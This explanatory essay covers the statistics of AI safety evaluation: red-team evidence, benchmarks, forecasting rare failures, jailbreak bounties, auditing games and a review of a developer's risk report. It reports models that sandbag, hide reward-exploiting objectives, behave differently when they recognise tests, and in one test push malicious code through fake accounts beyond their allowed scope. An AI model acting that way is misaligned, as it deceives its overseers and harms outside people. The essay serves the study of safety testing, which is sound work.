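| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. At a harm rate of 1%, a clean run is strong evidence, cutting the odds of elevated risk to about a fourteenth of what they were. At 0.1%, a model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time, and a clean run multiplies the odds of elevated risk by 0.77. Someone who was 50% sure that the model had elevated risk should still be 44% sure after a clean run.

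A tester who can run at most 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds if the harm rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is that rare, because nobody has good measurements.

The right value of $\tau$ depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts with even odds. The regulator should then require $\tau = 0.01$, the bottom row of the table.

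These numbers are high partly because the alternative is a model that also misbehaves, but half as often. If the alternative were a model that never misbehaved, 69 clean prompts would halve the odds that the tested model misbehaves 1% of the time. Comparing two models directly takes far more prompts. Kaur estimates that a tester would need about 3,700 per model for an 80% chance of detecting that one fails 1% of the time and the other 0.5%.

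Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 for 520 prompts at a 1% harm rate. In that case, even a single failure counts in the model's favour. A model with elevated risk would fail about five times in 520 prompts and an acceptable one two or three times, so one failure is fewer than expected from either and cuts the odds of elevated risk to about a seventh of what they were. A single failure counts against the model only when the harm rate is below about 0.27%. If the client wants to know whether the model can ever produce a certain output, though, one reproducible failure is nearly conclusive in a way that no clean run can be.

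Like the rule of three, these calculations apply to real use only if the test prompts resemble real prompts. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

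### Why a skilled campaign can be worth thousands of prompts

The same reasoning applies to testers who adapt their attacks. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against a model with elevated risk, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

This is the ratio $1-d$ for a clean penetration test, adjusted for campaigns that succeed even against acceptable models. The table uses Kaur's invented rates.

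| Success against elevated risk | Success against acceptable risk | Odds after one failed campaign | Odds after five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Cut to a ninth | Cut to 1/59,049 |
| 90% | 85% | Cut to two-thirds | Cut to about an eighth |
| 90% | 90% | Unchanged | Unchanged |

One failed campaign of the first kind provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. All three campaigns have the same attack success rate against risky models, but a failed campaign of the third kind provides no evidence. Such a campaign might use a judge that counts almost any answer as harmful, so it would be equally unlikely to fail whether or not the model was risky.

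A developer who reports only that a red team usually succeeds elsewhere has therefore given half the necessary information. To measure $q_1$, testers can run the same campaign on a positive control, a model they know has the dangerous ability. This is like planting flaws in a computer system. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their campaigns succeed against them. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

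An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial needs a different person, starting over without the first expert's notes. But five campaigns by people with the same training would probably still miss the same things, so a figure like 1/59,049, which assumes the campaigns are independent, isn't credible.

### When prompts are not separate trials

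Benchmarks have a milder version of this problem, because their writers often produce many prompts by rewording a few templates. If a model refuses one wording, it will probably refuse the others.

The table shows how much evidence a clean result provides if the 520 prompts consist of 52 templates with ten wordings each and the harm rate is 1%. The middle row uses the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model for clustered results, which Kaur recommends.

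| Answers to wordings of the same template | Odds of elevated risk after a clean run |
|---|---|
| Independent | Cut to about 1/14 |
| Slightly correlated (0.1) | Cut to about 1/6 |
| Always the same | Cut to about 3/4 |

In the last case, the tester has effectively run 52 trials, which provide evidence as weak as 520 independent prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%.

Readers of a published result often can't tell which row applies. Anthropic's document on its 2023 model Claude 2 reported that four of 328 test prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Anthropic collected five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were bad. For one of the four prompts, about half the responses were bad. Kaur looked at nine such documents from AI developers and found only one result with exact counts of both failures and trials. None of the documents gave the correlation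 between trials.

A model's answers can depend on each other more strongly if it detects that it is being tested and behaves well throughout for that reason. Every answer then has the same cause, so thousands more prompts would add almost no evidence.

### From a small test to billions of requests

A model in wide use may receive billions of requests, far more than any test can include. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast such a model's failures from small tests in which nothing goes wrong.

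Jones and colleagues get more information from each request by estimating the chance that it produces the forbidden output, even if that chance is tiny. They then use the riskiest requests in the test to estimate how the highest chance grows as the sample gets larger. If $p(n)$ is the chance for the riskiest of $n$ requests, they assume that $-\log p(n)$ falls by a constant factor each time $n$ is multiplied by ten. In practice, they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores on a transformed scale and extend it.

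For example, suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The method applies the same factor to each further tenfold increase in requests, so it predicts an exponent of 2.25 for the riskiest request in 10,000, a chance of about 0.6%, and a chance of about 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

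Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models, mostly with requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their misuse settings, they came that close 72% of the time. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

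The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. The probabilities were often tiny, so a large relative error could still be a small absolute one, but a developer couldn't rely on a single forecast.

The method also assumes that the test requests come from the same source as the real ones, so it does not account for attackers who adapt. As Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) explain in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, if one prompt in 100 million is of a dangerous kind, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, while ten billion real prompts would contain about 100. The line then describes only the prompts that the test included.

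Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a dataset, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast, which reduced the forecasting errors in their experiments. This training would help most with the kinds of requests that the developer already knows to include in it.

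Other researchers make rare failures more common so that they can estimate how often they occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes altering a model so that it gives harmful answers more often to a request the tester has chosen, then correcting for the alteration. With 500 samples, the method can estimate a chance of about one in 10,000 that the request produces a harmful answer, while 500 ordinary samples would include no harmful answers 95% of the time.

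### Anthropic's classifier trials

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic ran two large tests of classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations and block dangerous ones. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that gets answers to a whole set of forbidden questions.

The first test, in 2024, was a private bounty with a prize of up to $15,000. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it over two months. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a newer version to the public for about a week. 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on it, and four of them got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

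The public trial tested a changed system, so its result doesn't strictly contradict the private one. The prototype in the bounty refused too many harmless requests, and Anthropic had made the new version less strict. But even for an unchanged system, the first result was weaker evidence than 3,000 hours might suggest. If each person counts as one trial, 183 failures put the share of such people who could succeed below about 1.6%. One success among the 339 people in the public trial is a rate of 0.3%. If that was the true rate all along, a group of 183 people would find nothing 58% of the time.

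Later results also include how long the testing took. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that about 1,700 hours of attacks on its next generation of classifiers had found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first and more than seven hours in the second.

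AISI's result is more useful than a pass or a fail because it gives developers a rough estimate of how much skilled work the safeguard can withstand. The two organisations' hours are not comparable, since their testers, targets and definitions of success differ. Seven hours is a large improvement on ten minutes, but a determined attacker could easily spend seven hours.

Tests of a safeguard also don't show what happens where it is switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. Like the clinic's forgotten server, those conversations were outside what even the best test could cover.

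### Models with planted faults

Researchers can measure what testers miss by deliberately giving a model a fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from the programs that rate a model's answers during training, including by exploiting their mistakes. The model avoided revealing this. Four teams then investigated it without knowing its objective.

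The three teams that found the model's hidden objective could examine its internal workings and training data. The fourth team failed to find it and could only send the model messages and read its replies. Most outside red teams have similarly limited access, so a clean report from them may be weak evidence that a model has no hidden objectives.

Only one team was in the weaker position, so the difference could partly be luck or skill. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a detection probability as low as 37%. The training data included documents that described the scoring programs' mistakes, which gave the teams clues that a naturally occurring objective might not leave.

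Anthropic later had AI agents play the same game. In results published in July 2025, a single agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time, so a clean report from one run would have been almost no evidence that the model lacked a hidden objective. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42%. This gain shows that some investigations turned up clues that others missed, much as some of the ten professionals on the university network found things that others missed.

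### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

Unlike a server, which can't hide a weak password, a model may have an ability that it doesn't show. Elicitation is testers' effort to draw out what a model can do. If they use poor instructions or give the model the wrong tools, they may wrongly conclude that it can't do something. GPT-5's score on the university network, for example, was almost three times as high in ARTEMIS as in CyAgent.

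A model could also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues at AISI, one team trained five models, some of which did worse than they could under certain conditions. Another team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Examining the models' answers did not work because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones convincingly.

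Extra training worked much better at recovering the hidden ability, and a single correct example of the task was enough. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. In Kaur's terms, $q_0$ was too high. A developer who only wants to know how dangerous the model is can accept this, because only the final level of ability matters for that purpose. The method also requires a correct example, which may be difficult to get for tasks beyond human experts.

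These models underperformed because researchers had trained them to. The experiment shows that testers could miss sandbagging, but not how often it happens.

Weak studies of people can also fail to detect a model's dangerous ability. Some developers test whether volunteers do better at a risky task with a model's help than without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, criticise the existing studies for having too few participants and missing control groups. A small study will often find no significant difference even if the model helps a lot. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend that researchers decide beforehand how much help would be dangerous, then test whether the data rule out an effect that large.

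### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during its automated behaviour tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that in 43% of transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

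How much to discount a clean result depends on which tests the model recognised and whether recognition changed its behaviour, so a flat 43% discount would be a mistake. If the recognised tests were a random selection, and the model hid all its misbehaviour in them, the developer could make up the loss by running fewer than twice as many tests. But models may recognise exactly those tests that would otherwise expose them, such as ones offering an implausibly good opportunity to cheat, and the loss could then be nearly total. Recognition could also make no difference to the final behaviour. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect, which makes the percentage hard to use.

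Recognition can also make behaviour worse. In July 2026, AISI discovered that Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test with internet access. AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, but that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

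In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less prominent results. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real.

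This advice makes sense, because a model that too readily believes it is in a simulation could cause harm outside one. It also makes good results harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in these tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognized the test. A clean transcript would fit either explanation.

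Developers can look for misbehaviour in records of what models have already done, but these searches can also miss cases. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude reached real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. The second search is much better evidence than the first, partly because it found all four known cases again, which served as a small positive control, although the searchers already knew what those cases looked like.

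### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In an August 2026 report on the risks from its models, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from very low in February.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment would cause little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. To support the last claim, it cites experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how Anthropic trained the new models, and tests of their behaviour. It also argues that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if these judgements were wrong.

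Several arguments together can justify more confidence than any one of them, but only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. If models had been recognising tests for several generations, Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of new ones could both be misleading for that reason. The limitations Anthropic lists in the report include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes, as well as hidden abilities and sudden changes as models grow.

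METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

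METR's reviewers thought that Anthropic might well have obtained similar test results from a more dangerous model. If so, the likelihood ratio was close to one, and the results could do little to lower the odds that the model was dangerous. Most of the confidence in its safety then had to come from elsewhere. A model's limited ability is a reasonable basis for confidence in that model, but not in a much stronger successor.

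Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and ran no new tests of the models, so they were judging Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explains that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. It wants outside evaluators to see that evidence and publish their conclusions. It also says evaluators need to understand how tests can go wrong, such as when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

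Better access should help with some of these problems, and the team that failed in the auditing game lacked it. But insiders also lack proven methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled ways to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests. Until researchers can show how often their methods catch a model that would try to undermine human control, even an evaluator with full access will have to guess the detection probability.
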